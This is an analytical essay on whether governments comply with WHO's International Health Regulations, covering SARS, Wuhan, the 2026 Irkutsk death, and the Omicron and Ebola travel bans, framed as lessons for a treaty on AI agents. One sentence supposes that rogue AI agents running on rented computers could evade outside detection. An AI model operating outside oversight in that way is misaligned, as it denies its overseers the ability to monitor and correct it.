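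| Damage to tourism or trade | 33% |

More offices worried about what WHO would do with a report than about their own lack of authority. Article 11 is meant to ease this worry by restricting how WHO may share information, but it does not seem to have worked very well. The worry is reasonable, because the restrictions no longer apply once an outbreak becomes serious enough, which is also when publicity would do the most harm.

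When WHO learns of a possible outbreak from the press or another outside source, Article 10 lets it ask the government concerned for verification, and the government must at least acknowledge the request within 24 hours. Ramakrishnan reports that WHO sent 255 such requests in 2025 and that governments answered 61% of them in time, which leaves about 100 late or missing replies. Medicus Mundi International, a network of health organisations, asked WHO in May 2026 to explain the delays. The 61% figure is perhaps the nearest thing to a worldwide compliance rate, and it is low for a duty that a one-line email would satisfy. Some replies were surely late because an office was unstaffed over a weekend, and the figure does not distinguish these from deliberate silence.

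### Why a breach costs nothing

A government that notifies late or not at all faces no fine and loses no rights under the Regulations. Another government harmed as a result could raise a dispute under Article 56, but every step depends on consent. The two governments must first try to settle the dispute by negotiation, mediation or other peaceful means. If that fails, they may agree to refer it to WHO's Director-General, who can try to help them agree but cannot impose a result. Binding arbitration requires both governments to have accepted it. Even then, the injured government would struggle to prove its case, because only the other government's ministry knows when it finished its assessment. A dispute between WHO and a government goes to the World Health Assembly, where the accused government's allies also vote.

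Public criticism could serve as a penalty of sorts, but WHO uses it sparingly. Its 2024 report to the Assembly devotes one sentence to the previous year's delays in notification and verification and names no country. In November 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the Director-General told the Assembly that many countries had not done enough to inform WHO about outbreaks, according to Down To Earth's *Countries don’t report disease outbreaks soon enough*. WHO's caution is understandable, since it needs the same governments to let its experts in during the next outbreak.

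The committee created by the 2024 amendments does not change this. The European Commission's *Proposal for a COUNCIL DECISION on the position to be taken* (2026) describes the committee's purpose as helping governments carry out the Regulations, with particular attention to assistance and financing. The committee had to adopt its terms of reference by consensus, so any government that opposed scrutiny could block it. The draft terms for its first meeting, due to open in Geneva on 31 August 2026, described it as "a forum and a community of practice" and mentioned peer learning. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026), in *WHO: Draft ToR of IHR Implementation Committee*, objected that this would weaken the oversight that governments had set out to create.

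There is a case for not punishing late reports. A government that expected punishment might never report, particularly if it thought the outbreak would end unnoticed. A penalty helps only if outsiders have a good chance of discovering what the government hid. The Regulations have no inspectors, so WHO depends on journalists, doctors and services such as *ProMED-mail* to discover hidden outbreaks.

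### The American withdrawal and a smaller WHO

The United States left WHO in January 2026, a year after President Trump ordered the withdrawal. It probably still has a legal duty to notify WHO under the Regulations. Phelan and Gostin treat being a WHO member and being bound by the Regulations as separate matters, and the European Commission lists the Holy See, Liechtenstein and Palestine as bound, none of which is a WHO member. But the Regulations carry no penalties, so compliance depends on habit and working relationships, and the withdrawal damages both.

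The United States used to report routinely. By the end of 2011, WHO had posted 24 American events on its secure website for focal points, according to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*. Half concerned influenza, and the rest included botulism, contaminated heparin (a blood thinner) and an oil spill. If American officials stopped reporting, other governments would lose this information, and the public might not notice for some time, because notifications are confidential by default.

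Health Policy Watch's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly* records that the United States missed the Assembly for the first time in May 2026. The Assembly suspended American voting rights for 2027, a penalty it normally uses for unpaid dues and does not use for failure to report outbreaks. Argentina has also withdrawn from WHO. The loss of the United States is a particularly bad sign for a treaty on AI agents, which would need American participation because several of the leading developers are based there.

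WHO also has less money and fewer people. Ramakrishnan reports that an independent oversight committee found the emergencies programme had lost 23% of its staff. Donors met only 58% of WHO's emergency appeal for 2025, a drop of 37% from the year before. These cuts threaten WHO's own monitoring, the part of the system that depends least on governments' goodwill. WHO assessed 472 events in 2025, and its staff must read press reports, decide which ones to ask governments about and follow up when ministries do not reply. No figures yet show that reporting has slowed as a result, and the 61% reply rate for 2025 cannot show a trend on its own.

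### The case that the system mostly works

People who run the system tend to be more positive about it than its critics. Li and Li (2019), in *Public health event communication under the International Health Regulations (2005)*, reviewed a decade of messages between WHO and governments in the Western Pacific and concluded that the arrangement had worked. Both worked for the WHO office whose performance they were describing, so their conclusion needs some independent support.

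Some evidence suggests that governments report health events rather than hide them. PAHO (2021) traced how it had learned of 73 events in the Americas during 2020 and 2021. National authorities were the initial source for 51 of them (70%). PAHO found another 12 in the media and asked the governments concerned to confirm them. Eight did so, half of them within a day and a half. Impouma and colleagues found that African governments notified WHO of Ebola and other viral haemorrhagic fevers a median of one day after learning of an outbreak, faster than for any other group of diseases they studied.

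On this view, most notifications are routine. A ministry finds a case of avian influenza, reports it and gets advice, and nobody closes a border. Governments fail to comply only in the occasional outbreak that is new, frightening and expensive to admit. This defence is plausible and fits the surveys, in which many officials had no particular worries about contacting WHO early. In the survey by Anema and colleagues, 42% of focal points had none of the fears listed in the question.

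But the data support only part of it. Every study of delays starts from outbreaks that WHO eventually heard about, so the medians leave out any outbreak that a government hid successfully. Kluberg and colleagues also excluded laboratory accidents and deliberate releases, which governments are probably most tempted to hide. In the Americas, PAHO asked governments about 12 media reports, cases in which someone outside the government had raised the alarm first, and months later four of its requests were still unanswered.

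Average compliance is also the wrong measure of whether the Regulations work. Most outbreaks would stay small even if WHO didn't hear about them in the first 24 hours, but a few, such as SARS and COVID-19, do enormous damage. If governments reported 95 out of 100 outbreaks on time but the other five included the next pandemic, the Regulations would have failed at their main purpose.

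## When a government conceals an outbreak: SARS and after

China said nothing publicly about SARS for nearly three months after the first known case. Governments later gave WHO the right to act on reports from people outside government. WHO used that right to act on reports about Wuhan in December 2019 and about Irkutsk, a city in Siberia, in October 2026.

### From Guangdong to Beijing

The first known SARS patient fell ill on 16 November 2002 in Foshan, in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong. In December a cook infected hospital staff in Heyuan, also in Guangdong. Provincial experts investigated, and in late January they wrote a report describing the illness and recommending precautions for hospitals.

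*The SARS Epidemic and Its Aftermath in China* (2004), by the political scientist Yanzhong Huang, recounts that officials marked this report top secret, and that for three days nobody authorized to open it was available. The province then sent its hospitals a bulletin, but many staff had left for the Chinese New Year holiday. Chinese rules treated an outbreak as a state secret until the health ministry announced it, so a doctor or journalist who spoke about it before then risked prosecution. The secrecy also kept the news from hospitals that were about to receive patients.

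WHO had heard hints of the outbreak. On 27 November the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), a Canadian system that scans the world's news for signs of disease, picked up a Chinese report of a flu outbreak in Guangdong. WHO officials later said that they asked China about such rumours in December, and that China answered that it was seeing ordinary influenza.

On 10 February 2003 WHO's Beijing office received an email about a strange contagious disease that had supposedly killed more than 100 people in Guangdong in a week. The same day *ProMED-mail* published a reader's question, based on a message from a teachers' chat room, about closed hospitals and deaths in Guangzhou, the provincial capital. Chinese officials responded on 11 February that there had been 305 cases and 5 deaths since November and that the outbreak was under control. The email greatly overstated the number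 of deaths but correctly reported an epidemic.

The announcement did little to help other countries prepare. On 21 February a doctor from Guangdong, who had treated patients there and was already ill, checked into a hotel in Hong Kong. He infected at least 16 guests and visitors, and some of them carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March. Two weeks later China raised its count to 792 cases and 31 deaths in Guangdong by the end of February.

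By then the disease was also in Beijing. On 3 April the health minister said on television that the capital had 12 cases and 3 deaths. Jiang Yanyong, a retired surgeon from one of the city's military hospitals, had learned from colleagues that one military hospital alone had about 60 SARS patients. He wrote to two television stations, but neither broadcast his letter. *Time* magazine published his account on 8 April. The official figure left out patients in military hospitals because those hospitals did not report them to the city's health authorities.

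After Jiang's disclosure, a WHO team in Beijing gained access to military hospitals. *Time* reported that hospitals had driven dozens of patients around in ambulances or moved them to a hotel to hide them from the team. On 16 April the team estimated that the city had between 100 and 200 cases, while the official count was 37. Four days later the government admitted to 339 confirmed and about 400 suspected cases, and the Communist Party removed the health minister and Beijing's mayor from their party posts.

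WHO announced on 5 July that the outbreak was over. Its final count was 8,096 probable cases and 774 deaths in 29 countries and territories, with 349 of the deaths in mainland China.

### A silence that broke no duty in the Regulations

China had no duty under the Regulations to report any of this, because the 1969 text was still in force and SARS was not on its closed list. According to Rodier and colleagues, SARS confirmed that the old rules did not fit most new diseases.

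The old rules also limited what WHO could do about a government that kept quiet. As Baker and Fidler explain, WHO could use only the information that governments gave it. In 2003 WHO went beyond those rules by publicizing what it had learned from doctors and laboratories. In April, without clear authority under the Regulations, it also advised travellers to avoid Guangdong and Hong Kong. The World Health Assembly approved of this approach in May, asking the Director-General to take account of reports from unofficial sources, and the 2005 revision made the approach a permanent rule.

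The same silence would have breached the 2005 regulations. The provincial experts' report of January 2003 described a severe and unexplained pneumonia that had infected hospital staff, which is enough to answer yes to two of the questions in Annex 2 and so require notification. The health ministry might still have said that it had not finished its assessment, but it could not have argued that the disease was not on a list of notifiable diseases.

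### What WHO may do with an outside report

Article 9 lets WHO consider reports from any source, including newspapers, doctors, charities and anonymous emails. WHO must assess each report, pass it to the government concerned and try to get it verified before acting on it.

Under Article 10, the government must acknowledge WHO's request within 24 hours and, in the same period, send whatever public health information it has about the event. The second requirement is more demanding, because a government can acknowledge a request without telling WHO anything. WHO must then offer to help assess the danger. If the government declines and the risk is large enough, WHO can tell other countries what it knows.

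WHO can also learn of an outbreak from other governments. Baker and Fidler note that Article 9 requires a state to tell WHO within 24 hours if it finds evidence, such as an infected traveller, of a health risk abroad that could spread. A country can therefore conceal its own outbreak only until a case appears in another country.

The confidentiality rules also give governments a reason to report first. Article 11 limits what WHO may pass on from notifications, consultations and reports from other states, but not what it reads in the press or what a government tells it in answer to a request for verification. A health ministry that expects news of an outbreak to leak can keep more control over the information by notifying WHO before the press reports it.

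People who leak information get weaker protection. WHO must pass the information it receives to governments, and Article 9 allows it to keep a source's identity confidential only where this is "duly justified". Someone in Jiang's position would have to trust WHO to decide that confidentiality was justified.

### Where WHO hears of outbreaks first

*ProMED-mail* has run since 1994. GPHIN, which Canada built with WHO in the late 1990s, uses software to collect news articles and analysts to sort them. WHO now also runs Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources, a larger system that gathers news and other public reports in many languages.

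Very few of the signals WHO screens lead to a verified event. In the week of 15 to 21 June 2026, staff and software screened 666,000 signals, kept 36 for closer assessment and passed on 23 for action, according to WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026). WHO verified four new events that week through this work, or about one for every 166,000 signals.

Estimates of how many outbreaks reach WHO unofficially vary. For years WHO said that more than 60% of first reports came from unofficial sources, but in the PAHO figures for the Americas, the media were the first source for only about a sixth of events. Ramakrishnan's figures for 2025 suggest that, worldwide, WHO heard of roughly 54% of the events it assessed from somewhere other than the government concerned. This assumes that each of WHO's requests for verification concerned a different one of those events.

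These numbers do not all measure the same thing. The 60% describes first reports, many of which turn out to be false or trivial, while PAHO traced events that it had already decided to follow. Unofficial sources probably supply between a sixth and a half of the events that WHO takes seriously. When WHO first learns of an event from a newspaper, the government was not necessarily hiding it, because journalists are often quicker than ministries.

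Outside detection also depends partly on governments. Canada pays for GPHIN, and in 2019 officials there began to require senior approval for its alerts to other countries. According to *The Globe and Mail*, the alerts then stopped for more than a year, including the months when COVID-19 spread around the world.

### Wuhan, December 2019 and January 2020

On 27 December 2019 a hospital in Wuhan told district officials about several patients with unexplained pneumonia. On 30 December the city's health commission sent hospitals two internal notices about such cases, and both leaked onto social media within hours. That night a ProMED alert (2019) relayed Chinese press reports that several hospitals had isolated patients and that nobody yet knew whether the disease was SARS.

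The next day the commission published a statement confirming 27 cases. WHO's office in China found it on the commission's website, and WHO's scanning system picked up the *ProMED-mail* alert. WHO asked the Chinese government for verification on 1 January 2020, and China replied on 3 January with a report of 44 cases.

The process was far faster than in 2003. WHO knew of the outbreak about four days after the hospital's first report, and it told every government on 5 January. But the information that followed was slow and incomplete. Government laboratories had sequenced the virus's genome by the first days of January, according to an Associated Press investigation published in June 2020, and the health authorities told laboratories not to publish anything without permission. A team led by the virologist Zhang Yongzhen released a genome on 11 January without official approval. On 12 January,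 China sent sequences to WHO, and the authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification".

Wuhan reported no new cases between 12 and 16 January, although Thailand found the virus in a traveller from the city on 13 January. Chinese officials did not confirm until 20 January that the disease was passing between people. In recordings that the Associated Press obtained, a senior WHO official in Beijing complained that China was giving WHO information 15 minutes before it appeared on state television.

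In its white paper *Fighting COVID-19: China in Action* (June 2020), the Chinese government describes its conduct as open and transparent. It stresses how quickly the national health commission sent experts to Wuhan on 31 December, and it dates regular updates to WHO and other countries from 3 January. In January, however, Wuhan's mayor had said on state television that a local government could disclose information about an outbreak only once it had authorization. Huang had described much the same obstacle in Guangdong 17 years earlier.

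The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, produced one of two reviews that came out in May 2021. It praised Wuhan's doctors for spotting the disease quickly. In an earlier report, it had concluded that local and national authorities in China could have acted more forcefully in January 2020. But the Panel put much of the blame on the Regulations, which in its view "constrain rather than facilitate rapid action". It wanted WHO to have the power to publish outbreak information without a government's consent and to send investigators at short notice.

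A separate Review Committee examined how the Regulations had worked during the pandemic. It concluded that the text was largely sound but that many governments had applied the rules only in part, had not known them well enough, or had ignored them. The two reviews point to different remedies, because a better treaty would do little to change the behavior of a government that ignores the current one. Neither body was a court, and neither ruled that China had broken the law.

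Whether it did depends on which duty one has in mind:

- **Notification.** Critics argue that an unexplained cluster of severe pneumonia met two of the Annex 2 criteria by 30 December at the latest. China can answer that its experts reached Wuhan on 31 December and that the 24 hours started only when they had finished their assessment. A statement on a city's website is not a notification, which has to go through the national focal point, but it does make it hard to claim that China was hiding the outbreak's existence by that date.
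- **Verification.** China replied about two days after WHO's request, and Article 10 allows one. WHO's emergencies chief, Michael Ryan, later spoke of governments having 24 to 48 hours, which is more generous than the text.
- **Continuing information.** A delay of a week or more in sharing the genome of a new virus is hard to square with the duty in Article 6 to send timely updates. China could reply that its laboratories needed to check their results.

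The charge about updates seems the most serious, since other countries would have learned from the missing information how to test for the virus and how worried to be. It is also the hardest to prove, because the duty to send updates has no time limit. No government has brought a formal dispute against China under Article 56.

The leak makes it harder to judge the system favourably, because the city published its statement only after its internal notices had spread online. Nobody can know how long it would have waited otherwise.

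### Irkutsk, October 2026

Darya Shipilova, a 28-year-old employee of the Irkutsk Anti-Plague Research Institute, entered a hospital in nearby Shelekhov with severe pneumonia on 29 September 2026 and died in the night of 1 to 2 October. The same day, The Moscow Times published *Nearly 200 People Under Observation After Irkutsk Lab Worker Dies From Plague* (2026), which drew on local media and a regional leader's statement. Its headline gave plague as the cause of death, which nobody has confirmed. WHO learned of the death from media reports that day and wrote to Russia under the Regulations on 3 October.

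The 24 hours for a reply ran out on Sunday. That day Rospotrebnadzor, Russia's public health agency, announced that the worker had been diagnosed with pneumonia of unknown origin, according to AsiaOne's *UN health agency wants more details from Russia on suspected pneumonic plague* (2026). Rospotrebnadzor is also Russia's national focal point, so the focal point evidently had staff at work and some information to give. Yet Russia's answer reached WHO only on Tuesday, 6 October, according to Think Global Health's *Russia's Suspected Plague Incident and the Limits of Disease Reporting*, by Judy Twigg, a political scientist who studies Russia. Cullinan (2026), in *WHO Asks Russia For More Information About Death Of Plague Unit Employee*, dates the answer a day later, after a wait of more than three days. On either date Russia missed the deadline. Silvio Ciobanu, a WHO specialist on the Regulations,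 told reporters that the Regulations are "very explicit" about the 24 hours.

Russia did not name a cause of death in its answer. It told WHO that the region had no recent recorded cases of plague and that about 200 contacts were in quarantine. WHO then asked which tests the laboratories had run and whether a second employee also had pneumonia. It also offered help with plague and laboratory safety. At a briefing on 7 October, its Director-General said WHO could not yet carry out a full risk assessment. Maria Van Kerkhove, who directs WHO's work on epidemics, said, "We don't understand how she was infected."

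Pro-government Russian outlets deleted their reports of plague almost at once, according to Meduza's *A 28-year-old plague researcher died in Russia* (2026). Young's *Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague* (2026) cites a local news organization's report that security agents had escorted ambulances carrying some of the contacts. Young also found that a D.N. Shipilova from the institute had co-authored research on the plague bacterium that year. On 8 October the regional governor gave an all-clear and attributed the death to community-acquired pneumonia, according to Meduza's *Siberian governor announces 'all-clear' following death of Russian plague research institute employee* (2026). That term means the patient caught the illness outside a hospital, and does not identify the microbe.

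WHO's public notice of 10 October, *Pneumonia of undetermined etiology* (2026), gave Russia's answers to its further questions. Russia reported that tests on Shipilova and all her contacts had found no high-threat pathogens, that the contacts had stayed free of symptoms, that the laboratory had had no biosecurity incident, and that there had been no further severe pneumonia linked to the case. This corrected at least one account, Patnaik's *Suspected Cases of Pneumonia in Russia* (2026), published the day before, which had reported two deaths. WHO found no evidence of continuing transmission, but described the missing diagnosis as "a key uncertainty".

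Health officials were still waiting for answers in mid-October, according to The Straits Times' *Inside the plague research labs at the heart of a Russian mystery* (2026). WHO's *Disease Outbreak News*, which lists notices up to 17 November, contains no second notice about the case.

It is less clear that Russia should have notified WHO before WHO asked. While doctors suspected pneumonic plague, the case would probably have met the Annex 2 test, like the laboratory infection in the earlier example. If tests had ruled out plague by 2 October, a single case of unexplained pneumonia might not have met it. Only the Russian authorities know when the laboratories had their results. The quarantine of some 200 people suggests that local officials took the danger seriously at first, but it could also have been a routine precaution after any death at such an institute.

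The innocent explanation deserves some weight because doctors often fail to find the cause of pneumonia. In a large American study from 2015, Seema Jain and colleagues detected a pathogen in only 38% of adults in hospital with it. A post-mortem examination at a specialist institute should find the cause more often, but a result of "unknown" is not in itself evidence of a lie.

Nobody outside Russia can tell whether there was a laboratory accident. Twigg points out that Rospotrebnadzor owns the network of anti-plague institutes, runs the country's disease surveillance and handles all official communication with WHO. If there was an accident, the agency responsible for the laboratory is also the one answering questions about it. Twigg adds that Russia has spent four years accusing Ukraine of running secret biological weapons laboratories, which would make an accident at a Russian laboratory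 especially awkward to admit.

Twigg also argues that no international agreement obliges Russia to disclose a failure of containment. No global registry of high-containment laboratories exists, and governments have no general duty to report infections caught in them. Twigg's argument holds for an accident that threatens nobody abroad. If the infection could have become an international emergency, Article 6 would have applied whatever its origin, and would have required Russia to report the source of the risk where possible. A government can therefore avoid disclosing the source by deciding that the event was never notifiable.

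In an earlier case, the same agency had answered the same kind of request with a diagnosis. In late March 2025 a Russian Telegram channel spread reports of an unknown virus that made people cough up blood, according to NDTV's *Russia Dismisses Claims Of Blood-Coughing Mystery Virus, Cites Common Respiratory Infections*. WHO asked Russia about the reports. Within about a week, WHO's representative in the country said laboratory tests had confirmed that five reported cases were due to mycoplasma, a common bacterium. China Daily (2025) quotes him praising Russia's surveillance. The diagnosis was reassuring, however, and Russia lost nothing by sharing it.

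### What outsiders can and cannot bring to light

Outsiders notice effects such as full wards, quarantines and ambulances, and once they publicize what they have seen, a government finds it hard to deny that anything has happened. Guangdong gave its first figures the day after the email reached WHO, Wuhan confirmed its cluster the day after its notices leaked, and Rospotrebnadzor made a statement two days after the first press reports from Irkutsk. Press coverage prompted these admissions at least as much as the Regulations did. In two of the three cases officials spoke publicly before they had replied to WHO, and in the third WHO had no legal right to a reply.

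Outsiders can also check whether an outbreak is spreading. Pneumonic plague usually makes people ill within a few days, so a chain of infections from Irkutsk would probably have produced more patients by mid-October, some of them in other towns. The lack of such reports is better evidence than the governor's all-clear that the danger had passed, which was what neighbouring countries most urgently needed to know.

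The cause of an illness is harder for outsiders to establish, because the government controls the samples, test results and laboratory logs. In the earlier outbreaks, the missing facts came from those who had their own access to evidence. Jiang knew how many patients a military hospital had, Zhang had a sample of the virus, and Thailand had a patient. Irkutsk has had no such source and no exported case, and the cause of death is still unknown. Any reporting system that relies on outside detection also relies on insiders like Jiang and Zhang, who take risks. On 3 January 2020, for example, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the new disease.

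The Independent Panel proposed letting WHO send investigators at short notice to get this evidence directly. Governments left the proposal out of the 2024 amendments, so WHO still needs an invitation. Even with a right of entry, investigators could be misled, as they were when Beijing hospitals hid patients in ambulances, but hiding a few dozen people for an afternoon is easier than falsifying years of laboratory records.

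Without such a right, WHO has to ask repeatedly and know whom to ask, and both have become harder. Twigg reports that WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by a fifth and merged 76 headquarters departments into 34, and that scientific ties between the United States and Russia collapsed after the invasion of Ukraine. An American plague researcher who describes the director of the Irkutsk institute as a friend might once have learned more from a telephone call than WHO did from a week of official letters. Rogue AI agents could be harder still to detect from outside, because an agent can run on rented computers without producing anything as visible as full hospital wards.

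## When a government reports and is penalised: Omicron and after

In November 2021, South Africa and Botswana announced a new coronavirus variant within days of identifying it. Britain announced a flight ban the same evening, and dozens of other governments soon imposed their own restrictions. Uganda had much the same experience with Ebola in May 2026. The Regulations limit what other governments may do to a country that reports an outbreak, but only loosely.

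### What Article 43 allows

WHO's recommendations are only advice. Under Article 43, a government may impose an additional health measure if it protects health at least as well as WHO's advice would. The government must base its decision on scientific principles, the available evidence of a risk to health, and any specific guidance from WHO. If the evidence is insufficient, it may rely on other available information. The measure must also not restrict traffic or intrude on travellers more than a reasonably available alternative that would achieve "the appropriate level of health protection".

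Further duties apply to measures that significantly interfere with international traffic, which generally means refusing entry to people or goods or delaying them for more than 24 hours. A government that imposes such a measure must tell WHO within 48 hours and give its health reasons, which WHO shares with other states. It must also review the measure within three months. A country harmed by the measure can ask for consultations.

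*A Lesson Not Learned* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), by the legal researcher Reza Khabook, describes a duty to revise or remove a measure that WHO finds unjustified. The text of the regulations is weaker, because WHO may only ask the government that imposed the measure to reconsider. If that government refuses, the harmed country is left with the dispute procedure in Article 56, where every step depends on consent.

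The condition about alternatives depends on what level of protection is "appropriate", which Article 43 seems to leave largely to the government imposing the measure. A government that will not accept even one imported case can argue that only a ban is enough. That argument is weaker if the government still admits its own citizens from the same places, since they are as likely to be infected as foreigners who made the same trip. But governments usually have a legal duty to let their citizens come home, so exempting them does not prove that the ban was a pretext.

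### Omicron by date

On 11 November 2021, four foreign diplomats who were about to leave Botswana tested positive for COVID-19, and scientists there sequenced the samples. Around the same time, a private laboratory in South Africa noticed that its tests were not detecting one of the virus's genes. Both countries found a variant with more than 30 changes in the spike protein, which most vaccines target. By 23 November researchers had posted the first genomes on a shared database. South Africa reported the variant to WHO on 24 November, and both countries made it public on 25 November.

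That evening Britain announced that it would stop flights from six southern African countries at noon the next day. On 26 November WHO named the variant Omicron. The same day, European Union governments agreed to suspend travel from seven countries, and the United States announced an entry ban on travellers from eight, effective 29 November. WHO counted 56 countries with new travel measures by 28 November. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill at sequencing, saying that "excellent science should be applauded and not punished."

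The variant was already outside southern Africa. Hong Kong had found it in a traveller who arrived from South Africa on 11 November, and in a guest across the corridor in the same quarantine hotel. On 26 November Belgium reported a case in someone who had returned from Egypt and had no known link to southern Africa. On 30 November the Dutch public health institute reported Omicron in samples taken in the Netherlands on 19 and 23 November. Britain and the United States did not extend their bans to Belgium or the Netherlands.

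Britain took all 11 African countries off its list on 15 December. Its health secretary said Omicron was now spreading within Britain and around the world, so the list did less to slow it. The United States lifted its ban on 31 December, and on 10 January 2022 EU governments agreed to lift theirs.

Nobody has a good figure for the total cost to southern Africa. The region's tour operators surveyed about 600 South African businesses and counted roughly 1 billion rand (about $60 million) in cancelled bookings within days of the British announcement. Some of those tourists would have cancelled anyway because of the new variant. The bans also hindered the scientists who had raised the alarm. Tulio de Oliveira, who led much of the South African sequencing, warned that cancelled flights were delaying the chemicals that laboratories needed to track Omicron.

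### What the bans achieved

The governments that imposed bans had reasonable grounds at the time. In late November nobody knew whether Omicron caused worse disease or escaped the vaccines, and infections in the province around Johannesburg were rising fast. On 26 November Dutch officials tested about 600 passengers from two South African flights and found that 61 had COVID-19. Even a few days' delay was useful because it gave countries time to vaccinate more people. Britain was extending boosters to all adults and gave close to a million doses a day on its busiest days in December.

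If the number of infected travellers rises in proportion to infections in their country of origin, a travel ban that stops a share *f* of them delays arrivals by log₂(1/(1 − *f*)) doubling times. Stopping half of them delays arrivals by one doubling time, and stopping 80% by about 2.3. British officials estimated in December 2021 that Omicron infections were doubling every two to three days, so even a ban that stopped 80% of infected travellers would have delayed arrivals by only five to seven days.

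The real gain was probably smaller because travellers also brought Omicron from other places. *Genomic assessment of invasion dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1* (Tsui and colleagues, 2023) used more than 115,000 genomes to trace over 6,000 separate introductions into England. Six of the eight largest English lineages were already spreading on 22 November, before any ban. Omicron kept arriving afterwards from well-connected countries outside southern Africa.

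*Dispersal patterns and influence of air travel during the global expansion of SARS-CoV-2 variants of concern* (Tegally et al., 2023) estimates that South Africa accounted for only 1–2% of Omicron's spread between countries. Critics of the bans can cite that figure, but it is not conclusive, because the share would have been higher if other governments had not cut off South African flights. Even so, the evidence suggests that the bans delayed Omicron's spread by days at most, and that governments could have got much of the same benefit by testing and quarantining arrivals.

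### Earlier evidence that penalties matter

Governments had gone further than WHO advised even before Omicron, during the West African Ebola epidemic that began in 2013. WHO recommended against general bans on travel and trade, but Rhymer and Speare (2017) found in *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* that 58 countries exceeded or disregarded its advice. An independent panel that reviewed WHO's performance in 2015 put the share at nearly a quarter of WHO's members. Canada and Australia, both rich countries with strong hospitals, stopped issuing visas to people from the worst-affected countries.

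It is harder to show that governments report late because they expect to be penalised in this way. In *Concealing Disease* (2019), the political scientist Catherine Worsnop examined outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 and found evidence that unwillingness to report caused delays, as did weak surveillance. But researchers cannot observe unwillingness directly, so they have to infer it from what a country stood to lose.

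A study of meningitis in Africa comes closer to a natural experiment because the incentives changed twice. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) tracked reports to WHO from 54 countries between 1966 and 2002. After an outbreak linked to the pilgrimage to Mecca in 1987, pilgrims faced stricter vaccination requirements. Fewer countries then reported meningitis, and the drop was largest among those that had reported relatively few cases before. In 1996 an international scheme began to supply vaccine to countries that reported outbreaks, and some countries that had not been reporting began to do so. Other things changed over the period, including the disease itself, but the results fit the idea that governments respond both to penalties and to help.

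### Ebola in 2026

The Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) declared an outbreak on 15 May 2026, after laboratory tests had confirmed Bundibugyo virus in eight samples. Bundibugyo is a rare relative of the better-known Ebola virus and had no approved vaccine or treatment. According to WHO (2026), Uganda confirmed an outbreak the same day, after finding the disease in someone who had arrived from the DRC.

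Two days later the Director-General declared an international emergency. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) thanked both governments for their "frankness in assessing the risk" and advised that no country should close its borders or restrict travel or trade. The next day, 18 May, the United States barred most foreigners who had been in the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days. Uganda then had two confirmed cases, both in people who had come from the DRC, and South Sudan had none.

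The ban originally let American citizens and permanent residents enter after screening, according to *What Travelers Need to Know About Returning to the United States* (2026) from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). On 22 May the government extended the ban to permanent residents. That day WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) set out formal temporary recommendations against suspending flights or refusing entry, and rated the risk to countries outside the region as low.

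Other governments followed the American example. Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026) lists the measures in force by mid-July. Jordan suspended entry from the DRC and Uganda on 19 May, and Bahrain did the same for those two countries and South Sudan. On 26 May, Canada announced a 90-day ban on residents of all three countries. Thailand required a 21-day quarantine instead. According to Völkerrechtsblog, Canada tied its ban to the football World Cup, which it was about to host with the United States and Mexico.

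The European Union declined. Its Health Security Committee concluded on 22 May that even entry screening was unnecessary. On 9 June the United States urged European governments to impose restrictions before the World Cup, and a European Commission spokesperson replied that there was no evidence more border measures were needed.

Europe's refusal did not fully protect Uganda. The Dutch airline KLM cancelled its flights to Entebbe, Uganda's main airport, because other countries would not admit crew who had recently been there. Brussels Airlines kept its schedule but had to rearrange its crews, since the United States would turn away anyone who had flown to Uganda or the DRC in the previous three weeks. A few large countries can therefore penalise a reporting government even if most others follow WHO's advice.

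Uganda protested against the travel restrictions in June, when it had 19 confirmed cases and two deaths. Nearly all the patients were Congolese. Diana Atwine, the senior official in Uganda's health ministry, said that blanket restrictions "undermine confidence in countries that report outbreaks openly", according to The Standard's *Uganda slams 'unfair' Ebola air travel restrictions* (2026). On a visit to Kampala that month, WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, also warned that travel bans could damage trust and transparency and delay supplies and response teams, according to WHO's *Regional cooperation and vigilance will control the Ebola outbreak* (2026).

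In July the African Union's health agency, Africa CDC, asked the United States to take Uganda off its list, noting that Uganda had found no new case since 21 June and had finished monitoring all 836 known contacts (Xinhua, *Africa CDC urges U.S. to remove Ebola-related entry restriction on Uganda*, 2026).

### The American case and its weak points

The American government explained the ban in CDC's *Order Under Sections 362 & 365 of the Public Health Service Act* (2026), which renewed it on 13 July. Symptoms can take up to 21 days to appear, so airport screening will miss many infected travellers. A doctor infected in the DRC had reached France before being diagnosed. At the centre of the epidemic, about 80% of new cases had no link to a known patient, and the true number of cases may have been two to four times the official count. CDC also argued that it had limited staff to trace and monitor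 travellers, and that the ban let it concentrate on returning Americans.

These points count against WHO's claim that travel restrictions "have no basis in science". Confirmed cases in the DRC rose from 837 on 15 June to 1,873 on 12 July, doubling about every 23 days. By the same arithmetic as for Omicron, a ban that stopped 80% of infected travellers would delay arrivals by nearly eight weeks. *Assessing the impact of travel restrictions on international spread of the 2014 West African Ebola epidemic*, by Poletto and colleagues, suggests from simulations that the cuts in air traffic up to August 2014 delayed spread to new countries by only a few weeks. WHO also warned that closed borders push people towards unmonitored crossings, which is a serious problem between Uganda and the DRC but hardly applies to flights across the Atlantic.

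The ban may not have met Article 43's condition about alternatives. People infected with Bundibugyo virus do not pass it on until they have symptoms, as CDC's order states, so a country that can monitor each arrival for 21 days can isolate infected travellers before they infect many others. The United States was already doing this for its citizens, and for permanent residents until 22 May. CDC's best reply is that it is short of staff, and monitoring ten times as many people would be harder. But in a very rich country, a staff shortage is a weak reason to shut out travellers because they have been in Uganda.

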